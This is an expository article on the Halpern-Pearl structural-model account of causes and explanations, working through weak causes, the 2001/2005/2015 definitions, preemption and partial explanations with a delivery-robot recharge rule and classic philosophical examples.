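# Causal explanations of agent actions: weak cause, minimality and non-triviality

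## Causal models, interventions and the listener's knowledge

A person who sees a delivery robot leave its route and drive to a charging dock may ask why. A causal explanation names facts that brought the action about, such as a low battery and a nearby dock. Philosophers have long argued over what makes such an explanation good. Computer scientists took up the question because they wanted people to understand what automated systems do and judge whether to trust it.

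*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) describes a passenger whose self-driving car has been stopped behind a truck for a long time. The car may be waiting for the truck to move, waiting for a chance to pass it, or malfunctioning, and the passenger can't tell which. People mostly ask for explanations when something clashes with their expectations, so a useful answer depends on what the passenger expected as well as on what the car is doing.

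Much later work starts from the definition of explanation that the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl gave in the second part of *Causes and Explanations* (2005). A first version had appeared at a conference in 2001. Roughly, they define an explanation as a fact that the person asking does not know for certain but that, if true, would be a cause of the explanandum (the thing to be explained), however the person's other uncertainties turn out. To make this exact, they need a model of what depends on what and a description of what the person knows.

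### The robot as a causal model

Suppose the robot follows a simple rule. It recharges if its battery is low and a dock is near, and it also recharges whenever a service is due. Four variables describe the situation, each with value 1 for true and 0 for false: Low, Near, Service and Recharge. The rule is then

Recharge = (Low and Near) or Service.

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations like this one. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and each endogenous variable has an equation that gives its value as a function of the other variables. All four of the robot's variables are endogenous. The equations for Low, Near and Service each copy the value of one exogenous variable. These three exogenous variables could represent the day's mileage, the map of docks and the maintenance calendar, respectively.

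A context is one setting of all the exogenous variables. Because of the copying, the triple (Low, Near, Service) identifies it, so (1,1,0) is the context with a low battery, a dock nearby and no service due. Each of the eight contexts determines the values of all the other variables in the model, including whether the robot recharges.

The copying is needed because only endogenous variables can be causes in this framework. If the modeller made the battery level exogenous, "because the battery was low" would be ruled out as an answer from the start. Halpern and Pearl, in the first part of *Causes and Explanations*, give the example of a fire. Someone who takes oxygen for granted can leave it in the background, whereas someone studying fires on Mount Everest might want it in the model, where it could count as a cause. Two closely related models can therefore give different causes for the same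 event. Halpern and Pearl regard this as a merit, since the dispute is then about which model describes the world better, which is what people argue about in court anyway. That is reasonable, but it also means that an explanation is only as good as the model behind it. A modeller who forgot to include servicing, for example, could not explain why a robot recharges with a full battery.

Halpern and Pearl mostly restrict themselves to acyclic models, in which one can order the variables so that each depends only on earlier ones. This guarantees exactly one solution for every context. Putting times on the variables keeps a model acyclic even when a robot's battery level affects whether it recharges and recharging changes the battery level. For example, a low battery at noon leads to recharging at noon, which leads to a full battery at one o'clock.

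A programmer could have written the robot's rule, but many agents compute their own rules. A common framework for this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each state after taking a given action in a given state, and a reward for each transition. A policy π assigns an action to every state, and a planner searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight. If a state consists only of the values of Low, Near and Service, the recharge equation compactly describes part of a policy by specifying the states s in which π(s) is to recharge.

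### Interventions and the direction of explanation

The equals sign in a structural equation works like an assignment in a programming language, where the right-hand side determines the left-hand side but not the reverse. This asymmetry shows under an intervention, which replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves every other equation alone. The formula [X←x]φ means that φ would hold if an intervention set X to x. It is true or false relative to a model and a context.

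In the context (1,1,0), the robot recharges, since (1 and 1) or 0 equals 1. To find out what would have happened with no dock nearby, we replace the equation for Near with Near = 0. The equations for Low and Service don't change, so Low is still 1, Service is still 0, and Recharge becomes (1 and 0) or 0, which is 0. So [Near←0](Recharge = 0) is true in this context. We can also force Recharge to 0, perhaps by covering the charging port. This replaces only the equation for Recharge. The dock is still nearby, so [Recharge←0](Near = 1) is true.

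The same calculation for each context in which the robot recharges gives these values of Recharge:

| Context (Low, Near, Service) | No intervention | Near←0 | Service←0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0,0,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The asymmetry between the two sides of an equation deals with a problem that had troubled earlier theories of explanation. In the mid-twentieth century the philosopher Carl Hempel proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws of nature and particular facts. But deductions often work in both directions. From the height h of a flagpole and the angle θ of the sun above the horizon, one can derive the length of the shadow, h/tan θ, and this seems to explain the shadow well. From the shadow's length s and the same angle, one can also derive the height of the pole, s·tan θ, yet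 hardly anyone would say that the pole is ten metres high because of its shadow. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, put the difference down to the fact that the pole causes the shadow and not the other way round.

Replacing deduction with probability does not supply the missing direction. Salmon had earlier proposed that the facts that explain an outcome are those that change its probability. But different causal structures can produce the same probabilities. If A causes B and B causes C, the three variables can have the same statistical relationships as they would if B caused both A and C, and no amount of data on how they vary together would distinguish the two cases. A structural model includes the direction. The height of the pole is on the right-hand side of the shadow's equation, so intervening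 on the pole changes the shadow, while intervening on the shadow, say with a lamp, doesn't change the pole.

Halpern and Pearl define causation using a model that already contains causal relations. This might seem circular, but they say they are not trying to reduce causation to something else. The model holds general knowledge, such as that low batteries send robots to docks, and they use it to settle questions about single events, such as whether a low battery sent this robot to this dock today. Their definition of explanation is not circular either, because it uses only formal features of the model, none of which presupposes the notion of explanation.

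### What the listener knows

The other half of the definition goes back to the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors (1980), who argued in *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations* that whether something is an explanation depends on what the person receiving it knows, as well as on the sentences involved. In his best-known example, a Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. A close friend who knows about the job needs to hear about the link between asbestos and cancer, while someone who knows about the link but has never met Mr Johansson needs to hear about his job.

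Urszula Chajewska and Halpern, in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (1997), set out the formal version that Gärdenfors later gave. It describes a person's epistemic state by a set of possible worlds with a probability distribution Pr over them. A fact X then explains an outcome E, which the person already accepts, if

Pr⁻(E | X) > Pr⁻(E) and Pr(X) < 1.

The minus sign marks the person's probabilities after their belief in E is removed. Without this step the definition would never apply, because someone who has watched the robot recharge assigns recharging a probability of 1, which no further fact could raise. The requirement that Pr(X) be less than 1 excludes facts the person already knows.

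Gärdenfors's definition lets in too much, however. Let F be almost anything that the person is unsure of, such as a coin's having landed heads. Then "the robot recharged and the coin landed heads" counts as an explanation of why the robot recharged, and it has the highest possible score, because it makes recharging certain. Direction is a problem here too. A falling barometer raises the probability of rain, but pushing the needle back up would not keep anyone dry. For the robot, imagine a lamp that lights up during charging. Learning that the lamp was on would make recharging very likely, and it would still be no answer to the question why the robot recharged. (It would be a good answer to a different question, namely why somebody believes that it did. Chajewska and Halpern think the two are easy to confuse.)

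Halpern and Pearl keep the idea that explanation is relative to knowledge and put causation in the place of raised probability. In the simplest case they assume that the person knows the causal model and is unsure only about the context. The epistemic state, K, is then just the set of contexts that the person considers possible. A listener who knows the recharge equation and sees the robot recharge can rule out (0,0,0), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), since the equation gives Recharge = 0 in all of them. That leaves five:

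K = {(1,1,0), (1,1,1), (1,0,1), (0,1,1), (0,0,1)}.

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, use an example with the same structure. Alice comes back from Rome with a tan. She could have got it from being in Rome while it was sunny there, or from something else, such as a tanning salon. Her friend Bob knows these possible causes and sees the tan, which also leaves him with five possible contexts.

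Further knowledge shrinks K. A listener who can also see that there is no dock nearby is left with (1,0,1) and (0,0,1). A service is due in both, so this listener can work out the reason without asking. A listener who does not know the robot's rule has a larger K, because they are also unsure of the equations. For such cases, Halpern and Pearl let K contain pairs of a model and a context, and they allow an explanation to include particular facts and also causal information, which Mr Johansson's friend lacked.

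K may also be wrong. The basic definition doesn't guarantee that the actual context is among those the listener considers possible, or that an explanation is true. Halpern and Pearl point out that adding either requirement has little effect on the rest.

### The four conditions

Relative to an epistemic state K, a set of facts is an explanation of an outcome if it meets four conditions:

1. The outcome happens in every context in K. The listener takes it as established and only wants to know why.
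2. In every context in K where the facts hold, they are a weak cause of the outcome. That is, the outcome depends on them, if not as things stand then under some permitted change to other variables. (Halpern and Pearl's own term in the second part of their paper is "sufficient cause".)
3. No proper subset of the facts would do the same work. This is minimality.
4. The listener considers it possible that the facts hold and also possible that they do not. The part about not already knowing them is non-triviality.

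In a shorter paper, *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard call this definition perhaps the most influential formal version of the view that explanation is about what would happen under interventions. However, they accept only its requirement that the outcome be established. They think the other requirements, to the extent that they are right, should follow from how a helpful speaker chooses what to tell a listener, rather than being written into the definition.

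The conditions that concern only the listener are easy to check in the robot example. The robot recharges in all five contexts in K, and each of Low = 1, Near = 1 and Service = 1 is true in some of them and false in others. Causation is harder to check. In (1,1,1) the battery is low, a dock is near and a service is due, but the robot would still have recharged if any one of these had been false. If a fact counts as a cause only when the outcome would not have happened without it, then none of the three on its own caused the robot to recharge.

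## Weak causes

Courts often decide whether an act caused an injury by asking whether the injury would have happened but for the act. No single fact passes this but-for test in (1,1,1). In the notation of structural models, X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome φ if X = x and φ are both true and [X←x′]¬φ is true for some other value x′, where ¬φ means that φ does not happen.

In (1,1,1), for example, Recharge would still have been 1 if the battery had been full, because (0 and 1) or 1 equals 1. The robot had two reasons to recharge, and either would have been enough on its own.

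The idea behind the test goes back at least to 1748, when David Hume defined a cause partly as something without which its effect would not have happened. In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis extended the idea to chains of events, each depending on the one before. Chains don't help here, because in this model nothing lies between the battery and the recharging.

Halpern and Pearl do not allow causes of the form "A or B", such as "the battery was low or a service was due", even when they pass the but-for test. This one passes because the robot would not have recharged if neither had been true. They argue that once all the facts are known, "A or B caused it" can only mean that A caused it or that B did. They admit to having no strong intuition about how best to treat such cases.

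### Dependence under a contingency

Their own solution is to run the but-for test in altered circumstances. Suppose no service had been due in (1,1,1). The robot would then have recharged because its battery was low, and with a full battery it would not have recharged. This change, Service = 0, is a contingency. It does not change the context, so the maintenance calendar still lists a service, but an intervention stops the calendar from affecting the robot.

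Contingencies need limits. A set of facts X = x is a weak cause of φ in a context if it meets these conditions:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ are both true in the context.
- **AC2.** We can divide the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W, with X inside Z, and find values x′ for X and w for W such that
  - (a) [X←x′, W←w]¬φ, and
  - (b) [X←x, W′←w, Z′←z\*]φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, where z\* stands for the values that the variables in Z actually have in the context.

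AC1 excludes things that did not happen. A low battery can't have caused anything in (0,1,1), where the battery is full.

AC2(a) is the but-for test under the contingency W = w. Without it, every true fact would count as a cause, since (b) holds automatically when W is empty. But (a) alone is nearly as permissive. For example, if we switch off the lamp that lights up while the robot charges, and also set Low and Service to 0, the robot does not recharge. So (a) holds for the lamp, although the lamp does not affect whether the robot recharges.

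AC2(b) closes this gap by requiring that the outcome still occur under the contingency when the candidate cause keeps its actual value. With the lamp forced on and Low and Service still at 0, the robot does not recharge, so the lamp fails this condition. Informally, Z contains the process that leads from the cause to the outcome, and W contains the other variables. The contingency may remove factors that mask the effect of X, but it may not itself produce the change in outcome attributed to X.

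We can now check Low = 1 in (1,1,1). Let W contain only Service, and set it to 0.

- For (a), [Low←0, Service←0] gives Recharge = (0 and 1) or 0 = 0.
- For (b), keep Low at 1. With Service at 0, Recharge = (1 and 1) or 0 = 1. With Service left alone, Recharge = (1 and 1) or 1 = 1. Restoring Near to its actual value of 1 makes no difference in either case.

So Low = 1 is a weak cause, and the same contingency shows that Near = 1 is one too. For Service = 1, we set Low to 0 instead. The robot then recharges if and only if a service is due. All three facts are therefore weak causes in (1,1,1), though none is a but-for cause.

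The NESS test, which lawyers use, gives the same result here. It defines a cause as a Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set, and Halpern (2008) discusses it in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*. A low battery and a nearby dock together are enough for recharging, but neither is enough alone, so each is a necessary element of that set. A due service is a sufficient set by itself. Halpern finds the test intuitive but complains that its proponents never clearly define what makes a set sufficient, so he uses parts of AC2 to do so.

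### Weak causes and actual causes

AC1 and AC2 allow a weak cause to include irrelevant facts. If an arsonist drops a lit match and sneezes, and the forest burns down, then dropping the match is a weak cause of the fire, and so is dropping the match and sneezing. The pair qualifies because changing both facts prevents the fire. *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* (Eiter and Lukasiewicz, 2013) shows more generally that if a variable has no causal path to the outcome, adding its actual value to a set of facts or removing it never changes whether the set is a weak cause.

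An actual cause has to meet one more condition:

- **AC3.** No proper subset of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

This removes the sneeze, but it also removes some facts that matter. In (1,1,0), where no service is due, the robot's action depends on both the low battery and the nearby dock. The pair {Low = 1, Near = 1} is a weak cause, but so is each of its members alone, so the actual causes are Low = 1 and Near = 1 separately, not the pair.

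An actual cause in this sense is closer to a contributing factor than to a complete account of why an event happened. Halpern and Pearl look for the complete account in explanations, which they define using weak causes and a separate minimality condition.

Eiter and Lukasiewicz use "weak cause" for what Halpern and Pearl call a "sufficient cause". In *Actual Causality* (2016), Halpern instead uses "sufficient cause" for facts that would bring about the outcome in any context. "Weak cause" is the safer term, because a weak cause need not be sufficient for the outcome. For example, a low battery is a weak cause of recharging in (1,1,0), but a robot with a low battery and no dock nearby may go on with its deliveries.

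### The original, updated and modified definitions

The version of AC2(b) given above dates from 2005. Halpern and Pearl's original 2001 definition required the outcome to hold with every variable in W at its new value. It did not also require the outcome to hold when only some of those variables change.

The difference shows up in (1,0,1), where the battery is low, no dock is near and a service is due. The robot recharges because of the service, not the low battery, since the battery rule needs a dock nearby. Yet Low = 1 passes the original test, because the test allows a contingency that adds a dock and removes the service (Near = 1, Service = 0). Recharge is then (1 and 1) or 0 = 1 with a low battery and (0 and 1) or 0 = 0 with a full one.

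Under the updated definition, we must also try each part of the contingency separately. Setting Service to 0 and leaving Near unchanged gives (1 and 0) or 0 = 0. The recharging stops even though the battery is still low, so condition (b) fails and Low = 1 is not a cause.

Mark Hopkins and Pearl found this problem using a story with the same equation. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B fires it, or if C loads and fires his own gun. A loads B's gun, B doesn't fire it, and C loads and fires his own. Under the original definition, A's loading of B's gun is a cause of the prisoner's death.

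Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, restricts contingencies much further. The variables in W may only keep the values they actually have. We can freeze Near at 0 in (1,0,1), but we can't imagine a dock there. AC2 then shrinks to a single requirement: there are a set W, with actual values w\*, and a setting x′ such that

[X←x′, W←w\*]¬φ.

Part (b) is no longer needed, because if X and W keep their actual values, nothing in the model changes and the outcome still happens.

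In (1,0,1), changing Low to 0 has no effect, whichever other variables we freeze, so Low = 1 is not a cause under the modified definition either. In (1,1,1), we can no longer set Service to 0 to show that the low battery mattered, because Service is actually 1. No single fact qualifies as a cause, but the pairs {Low = 1, Service = 1} and {Near = 1, Service = 1} do, since changing both facts in either pair stops the recharging.

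Here are the actual causes of recharging in each context, except Recharge = 1, which is trivially a cause of itself. A plus sign joins facts that are a cause only together.

| Context (Low, Near, Service) | Original (2001) | Updated (2005) | Modified (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0) | Low; Near | Low; Near | Low; Near |
| (1,1,1) | Low; Near; Service | Low; Near; Service | Low + Service; Near + Service |
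| (1,0,1) | Low; Service | Service | Service |
| (0,1,1) | Near; Service | Service | Service |
| (0,0,1) | Service | Service | Service |

The table illustrates two of Halpern's general results. All three definitions agree on but-for causes, and any fact that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause by itself under the other two. He thinks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to these parts.

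An advantage of the modified definition is that it distinguishes outcomes that required two events from outcomes that either event would have produced alone. If a forest fire required both lightning and a match, each is a cause, but if either would have started the fire, only the two together are a cause. The older definitions give the same answer in both cases.

The modified definition also avoids some strange results of the updated one. Suppose that 17 people vote for one candidate and 2 for another. Under the updated definition, each of the 17 is a cause of the victory and neither of the other 2 is. But if we add a third candidate for whom nobody votes, those 2 become causes of the victory as well. If 8 of the winner's supporters had switched to the third candidate, the count would have been 9 to 2 to 8. If one of the loser's 2 supporters had also switched, there would have been a tie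 at 9, so that person's actual vote prevented a tie. The modified definition does not allow us to move the 8 votes, so the losing voters are not causes.

The modified definition has awkward cases too. Halpern discusses a ranch where five people vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree against the first, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so they go. Halpern's intuition is that both of the first two votes were causes, but under the modified definition only the first is. The second is not, because if that person had voted to stay, the last four would have agreed against the first, whose vote to go would still have won. Adding variables that record which rule decided the outcome makes both votes causes.

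Halpern does not believe that anyone can prove a definition of causation right, only show that it is useful. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) starts from the idea behind the NESS test and combines formal notions of causal sufficiency with two readings of necessity, which yields twelve definitions of actual cause. One of them is equivalent to the modified definition. This gives the modified definition some independent support, though less than if the approach had yielded only one definition.

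### Is an actual cause always a single fact?

Every cause in the first two columns of the table is a single fact. Eiter and Lukasiewicz, and independently Hopkins, proved that this always holds under the original definition. A set of facts is an actual cause exactly when it is a weak cause with only one member.

If two facts, F and G, are together a weak cause, then under some contingency the outcome disappears when we change both. We can keep that contingency and change only G.

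- If the outcome survives, however many variables in Z we restore to their actual values, then F makes the difference once G has changed. So F is a weak cause by itself, with the change to G added to the contingency.
- If the outcome disappears for some choice of restored variables, then G makes the difference while F and those variables keep their actual values. So G is a weak cause by itself.

Either way, the pair violates AC3. For a larger set, let G stand for all the facts but one and repeat the argument.

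Weak causes allow an explanation to contain more than one fact, such as "the battery was low and a dock was near." If an explanation had to be an actual cause in each context, the theorem would limit it to one fact.

Halpern and Pearl assumed that the theorem still held for their updated definition, and they repeated it in both parts of the 2005 paper. Halpern showed in 2008 that it doesn't. In his counterexample, A and B both vote for a candidate, and two optical scanners, C₁ and C₂, record B's vote. The candidate wins if A votes for her or if both scanners read 1. But A has access to the scanners and will set them to 0 if he doesn't vote for her. The equations are

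C₁ = A and B, C₂ = A and B, Win = A or (C₁ and C₂).

The two scanner readings together are an actual cause of the win. With A set to 0 as the contingency, she wins if an intervention holds both scanners at 1 and loses if it sets both to 0. Neither reading is a cause alone. To make C₁ matter we have to set A to 0, but that also resets C₂ to 0, so she loses even with C₁ at 1. Under the original definition we could have kept C₂ at 1 as part of the contingency. The updated definition also requires us to try setting A to 0 while leaving C₂ to its own equation. The short argument above fails here because a variable that we hold at its actual value in one step may change when we stop holding it in another.

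Halpern also showed that the theorem still holds if no variable outside the set can affect the variables in it. An actual cause under the updated definition is then a single fact. In the robot model, Low, Near and Service each copy an exogenous variable and don't affect one another, so the result applies to them. It might not apply to a model with times, in which recharging at noon affects the battery at one o'clock. Halpern notes that causes are single facts in all the standard examples from philosophy and law, which may be why the error went unnoticed for three years.

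For the modified definition the theorem fails straight away, as the pairs in (1,1,1) show.

### When one cause gets there first

In (1,1,1) the robot's two reasons for recharging play the same role, but competing causes often don't. In a standard example of what philosophers call preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's throw is just as accurate and would have shattered the bottle if hers hadn't. Most people would say that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter and Billy's did not, but neither throw passes the but-for test.

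A model with only the two throws can't separate the children, since its equation, Shatter = SuzyThrows or BillyThrows, treats them alike. Halpern and Pearl add a variable for each rock's hitting the intact bottle:

- SuzyHits = SuzyThrows
- BillyHits = BillyThrows and not SuzyHits
- Shatter = SuzyHits or BillyHits

When both throw, SuzyHits is 1 and BillyHits is 0. Under the modified definition, Suzy's throw is a cause because if we hold BillyHits at its actual value of 0 and set SuzyThrows to 0, both hit variables are 0, so Shatter is 0. Billy's throw is not a cause because if we set BillyThrows to 0, SuzyHits is still 1 and the bottle still shatters. Holding other variables at their actual values doesn't change this, since SuzyHits can only be held at 1.

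*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) expresses this reasoning without structural equations. It defines A as a cause of B if A is a but-for cause of B given some further true fact. Suzy's throw is a but-for cause of the shattering given that Billy's rock didn't hit. No corresponding true fact about Suzy's rock makes Billy's throw a but-for cause.

The updated definition gives the same answer but takes more steps. For Suzy, we set BillyThrows to 0, and the bottle then shatters only if she throws. For Billy, we can set SuzyThrows to 0, and his rock would then hit the bottle. But AC2(b) also requires the outcome to still hold when we restore any variables in Z to their actual values, and the actual value of BillyHits is 0. If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock doesn't hit, the bottle doesn't shatter, so Billy's throw fails the test. AC2(b) includes the subsets Z′ to rule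 out cases like this.

Halpern and Pearl anticipate the objection that the extra variables write the answer into the model, and they offer a second model that uses times instead of owners. The bottle is hit at a given time if someone throws then and it has not already shattered. It is shattered at that time if it was shattered before or is hit then. These rules don't mention whose rock it is, but Suzy's throw is still the cause and Billy's isn't. Some variable does have to differ between the two stories. Halpern and Pearl compare this to evidence in a murder trial, where the side on which a bullet entered the body may show which of two people fired the fatal shot.

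The robot can face the same situation. Suppose its program checks the maintenance calendar first and looks at the battery only if no service is due. Then

- ServiceTrip = Service
- BatteryTrip = Low and Near and not ServiceTrip
- Recharge = ServiceTrip or BatteryTrip

Recharge has the same value as under the old rule in every context, but BatteryTrip is now 0 in (1,1,1). If we hold it there and set Service to 0, the robot does not recharge. The due service is therefore a cause by itself, and the low battery is no longer a cause or part of one. All three definitions agree on this. Halpern makes the corresponding change to a model of a forest fire and regards the new answer as correct, because the modeller has indicated which mechanism matters. Knowing when a robot recharges is therefore not enough to explain why it does, since two programs that behave identically can differ in what causes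 their behaviour.

### Far-fetched contingencies

Choosing among the three versions does not settle every case. Suppose an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard, knowing nothing of this, adds a harmless antidote, and the victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the victim's survival, but the original and updated definitions count it as a cause because it would have made the difference if the coffee had been poisoned.

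The equation Survive = NoPoison or Antidote has the same form as the equation for a fire that either lightning or a match would have started. Calling both the lightning and the match causes of the fire seems fine. Halpern concludes that any definition that uses only the equations must give the same answer in both stories, so something else has to distinguish them.

Halpern and Pearl suggested in 2005 that the modeller list the settings worth considering and ignore the rest. For example, if Billy agrees to water Suzy's plant but forgets, and the plant dies, we can leave out settings in which Vladimir Putin waters it. We can then blame Billy for its death and not Putin, who also failed to water it. But a fixed list doesn't always work. In a hospital with 100 doctors, if the one who is supposed to treat a patient forgets, we want to count only that doctor's omission as a cause of the patient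 still being ill. We can't leave out the settings in which one of the other 99 treats the patient, because if another doctor had been on duty instead, we would need the setting in which that doctor treats the patient.

Halpern instead ranks complete descriptions of the world by how normal they are. AC2(a) then requires the altered world to be at least as normal as the actual one. Poisoned coffee without an antidote is presumably less normal than unpoisoned coffee with one, in which case the antidote is not a cause. But this depends on the ranking, and the sample ranking in Halpern's paper gives rank 1 to any world with either poison or antidote in the coffee but not both. The two worlds are then equally normal, so the contingency is allowed. To exclude it, the ranking would have to treat poison as more abnormal than the antidote.

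The modified definition reduces the need for rankings, since it does not allow us to imagine poison that wasn't there. The antidote is then only part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint. In another version of the story, the assassin does poison the coffee, but only because the antidote is already in it, to make the bodyguard look good. The poison is now an actual fact, so we can hold it fixed, and if we take away the antidote, the victim dies. Under all three definitions, the antidote therefore caused the victim to survive, although the coffee would not have been poisoned without it. Halpern again uses normality to avoid this result.

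## Causing the outcome in every context where the explanation holds

Every test for a cause requires a known context. Someone who asks why the robot recharged is usually unsure of the context, so they can't run the tests. Halpern and Pearl therefore treat an explanation as the information that the listener needs to establish causation.

The first two of their four conditions make this exact. We write (M, u) ⊨ ψ when ψ is true in the model M and the context u. For a set of contexts K, an outcome φ and a set of facts X = x, the conditions are:

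- **EX1.** (M, u) ⊨ φ for every context u in K.
- **EX2.** X = x is a weak cause of φ in (M, u) for every u in K such that (M, u) ⊨ X = x.

To apply EX2, we run the weak-cause test in each context in K where the candidate facts are true, and reject the candidate if it fails in any of them. We test all of these contexts because the listener can't tell which one is the actual one. If a fact caused the outcome in some of them but not in others, learning the fact would not tell the listener why the outcome happened.

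### The five recharge contexts

For the listener who knows the recharge rule and has seen the robot recharge, K has five members. The table gives the result of the updated (2005) test in each, with a dash where the candidate is false.

| Context (Low, Near, Service) | Low = 1 | Near = 1 | Service = 1 | Low = 1 and Near = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0) | cause | cause | – | cause |
| (1,1,1) | cause | cause | cause | cause |
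| (1,0,1) | not a cause | – | cause | – |
| (0,1,1) | – | not a cause | cause | – |
| (0,0,1) | – | – | cause | – |
| Passes EX2? | no | no | yes | yes |

"A service was due" passes, because a due service is a cause of recharging wherever it occurs. "The battery was low" fails in (1,0,1), where no dock is near and the robot recharges only because of the service. "A dock was near" fails in (0,1,1), where the battery is full and the robot again recharges only because of the service. "The battery was low and a dock was near" passes, because it is false in both of those contexts.

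We could also rule out (1,0,1) by adding that no service was due. Low = 1 and Service = 0 are both true only in (1,1,0), where the low battery is a but-for cause, and a weak cause may include facts besides the but-for cause. The pair therefore satisfies EX2, although the lack of a service did nothing to make the robot recharge. Mentioning it is informative only because the listener can infer that a dock must have been near, so it is odd to cite it after "because".

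The two failures in the table depend on which test for a cause we use. Under the original 2001 test, Low = 1 is a cause in (1,0,1) and Near = 1 is a cause in (0,1,1), so each would pass EX2 on its own. *Complexity Results for Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* (Eiter and Lukasiewicz, 2003) bases its definition of explanation on the original test. By that definition, "the battery was low" fully explains the recharging, even to a listener who suspects that the robot only went to be serviced.

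### One match or two

Halpern and Pearl test their definition on an example in which two arsonists each drop a lit match in a dry forest. In one version, either match is enough to burn the forest down, while the other version requires both. The listener doesn't know who dropped a match and thinks lightning may have started the fire.

If one match is enough, "the first arsonist dropped a match" passes EX2, and so does the same statement about the second. If it takes both, neither statement passes. The listener considers it possible that only the first arsonist dropped a match and that lightning burned the forest down, and in that context the match was not a cause. Only the two matches together explain the fire. The equation for this version is

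Fire = (Match1 and Match2) or Lightning,

which is the robot's rule with different names.

Now suppose that both arsonists dropped matches and there was no lightning. If the fire needed both matches, each was a but-for cause, but neither explains the fire by itself. As Halpern and Pearl put it, naming one arsonist would only prompt a search for her accomplice. If one match was enough, neither was a but-for cause, yet each explains the fire by itself.

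The result also depends on what else the listener thinks could have happened. If only these two arsonists could have started the fire, and both were needed, then K contains a single context, so the listener already knows what happened and needs no explanation.

Because of EX1, the wording of the question also matters. In a story that Halpern and Pearl take from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, heavy rain falls in April, electrical storms follow in May and June, and the forest catches fire in June. Without the rain, it would have burned in May. Suppose the listener knows there was a storm in at least one of the two months, but not which, and doesn't know about the rain. The rain then explains why there was a fire in June, but not why there was a fire at all, because the forest would have burned in one month or the other anyway. Asking about June removes every context with a May fire from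 K, and in each remaining context where it rained, the rain satisfies EX2.

In one of those contexts, however, the only storm came in June, so the rain had no May fire to prevent. The rain still counts as a weak cause of the June fire, because the test allows a contingency in which there was also a May storm. EX2 is only as good as the test for weak cause it contains, and that test allows contingencies that have little to do with what happened.

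### Does the listener need EX2?

Harding and colleagues reject EX2 because people who explain something also claim that the fact they cite was a cause. "The robot recharged because its battery was low" is true only if the low battery was a cause, so the listener can rule out (1,0,1) and conclude that a dock was near. Similarly, when Alice tells Bob that she is tanned because she was in Rome, he can conclude that it was sunny there. By this argument, a fact can fail EX2 and still be a good explanation, since the listener can infer the missing information from the word "because".

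Their other objection concerns a listener who is unsure what causes what. A house with a thatched roof burns down during a drought. Bob knows about the roof and the drought, but he doesn't know whether such fires depend on the roof alone, the drought alone, both together or either one. Suppose only the roof in fact matters. "Because the roof was thatched" then seems to be the only good answer, but EX2 excludes it because Bob considers possible a model in which only the drought matters.

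Halpern and Pearl have a partial reply to the second objection. In their general definition, an explanation is a pair (ψ, X = x), where ψ is a piece of causal information, and EX2 applies only in models where ψ is true. If ψ is "thatched roofs make houses catch fire", the drought-only model drops out and EX2 holds. (Bob already knows that the roof was thatched, which causes separate trouble with the fourth condition.)

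The argument about "because" is harder to answer. If the listener may assume that the stated facts were causes, EX2 excludes no true statement of the form "because X = x". EX2 makes more sense for a system that reports bare facts and leaves the listener to work out what they caused, since the listener might not infer a dock that the system didn't mention.

### Partial explanations

A single context, however improbable, can make EX2 fail. *Explaining Image Classifiers* calls a later version of the condition "quite strong" and notes that it often does not hold in practice. Halpern and Pearl themselves use probabilities to relax the condition.

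Halpern and Pearl use an example from Gärdenfors that resembles the story of Alice's tan. Victoria may have got her tan on a sunny holiday in the Canary Islands or at a tanning salon. Most people would accept "she went to the Canary Islands" as an answer, but it fails EX2 because she might have gone there in cloudy weather and got her tan at the salon. Halpern and Pearl write that the only complete explanation is that she went to the islands and it was sunny. That is a little too strong, since a visit to the salon also causes a tan in every context where it occurs, but adding the sunny weather is the natural way to complete the answer about her holiday.

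They call the holiday alone a partial explanation and measure how nearly it succeeds. Let K′ be the largest subset of K relative to which X = x is an explanation. The goodness of X = x is then

Pr(K′ | X = x),

where Pr gives the listener's probabilities after learning of the outcome. Eiter and Lukasiewicz prove that if any such subset exists, K′ consists of all of K except the contexts where X = x is true without being a weak cause. The proof is short. If we put back a context where X = x is false, or one where it is a weak cause, none of the four conditions can stop holding, so the largest subset must include all of these.

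Goodness is therefore the probability that the fact was a weak cause, given that the fact is true. If the listener thinks it 90% likely that the islands were sunny, given that Victoria went there and has a tan, her holiday has a goodness of 0.9 as an explanation of the tan. A full explanation has a goodness of 1.

For the robot, suppose that the listener gives these probabilities to the five contexts:

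| Context (Low, Near, Service) | Probability |
|---|---|
| (1,1,0) | 0.5 |
| (1,1,1) | 0.1 |
| (1,0,1) | 0.1 |
| (0,1,1) | 0.2 |
| (0,0,1) | 0.1 |

The battery is low in the first three contexts, which have a total probability of 0.7. Low = 1 is a weak cause in the first two, which total 0.6, so its goodness is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. A dock is near with probability 0.8, and Near = 1 is a weak cause with probability 0.6, so its goodness is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The low battery is the better partial explanation because the context where it holds without being a weak cause is half as likely as the corresponding context for the dock.

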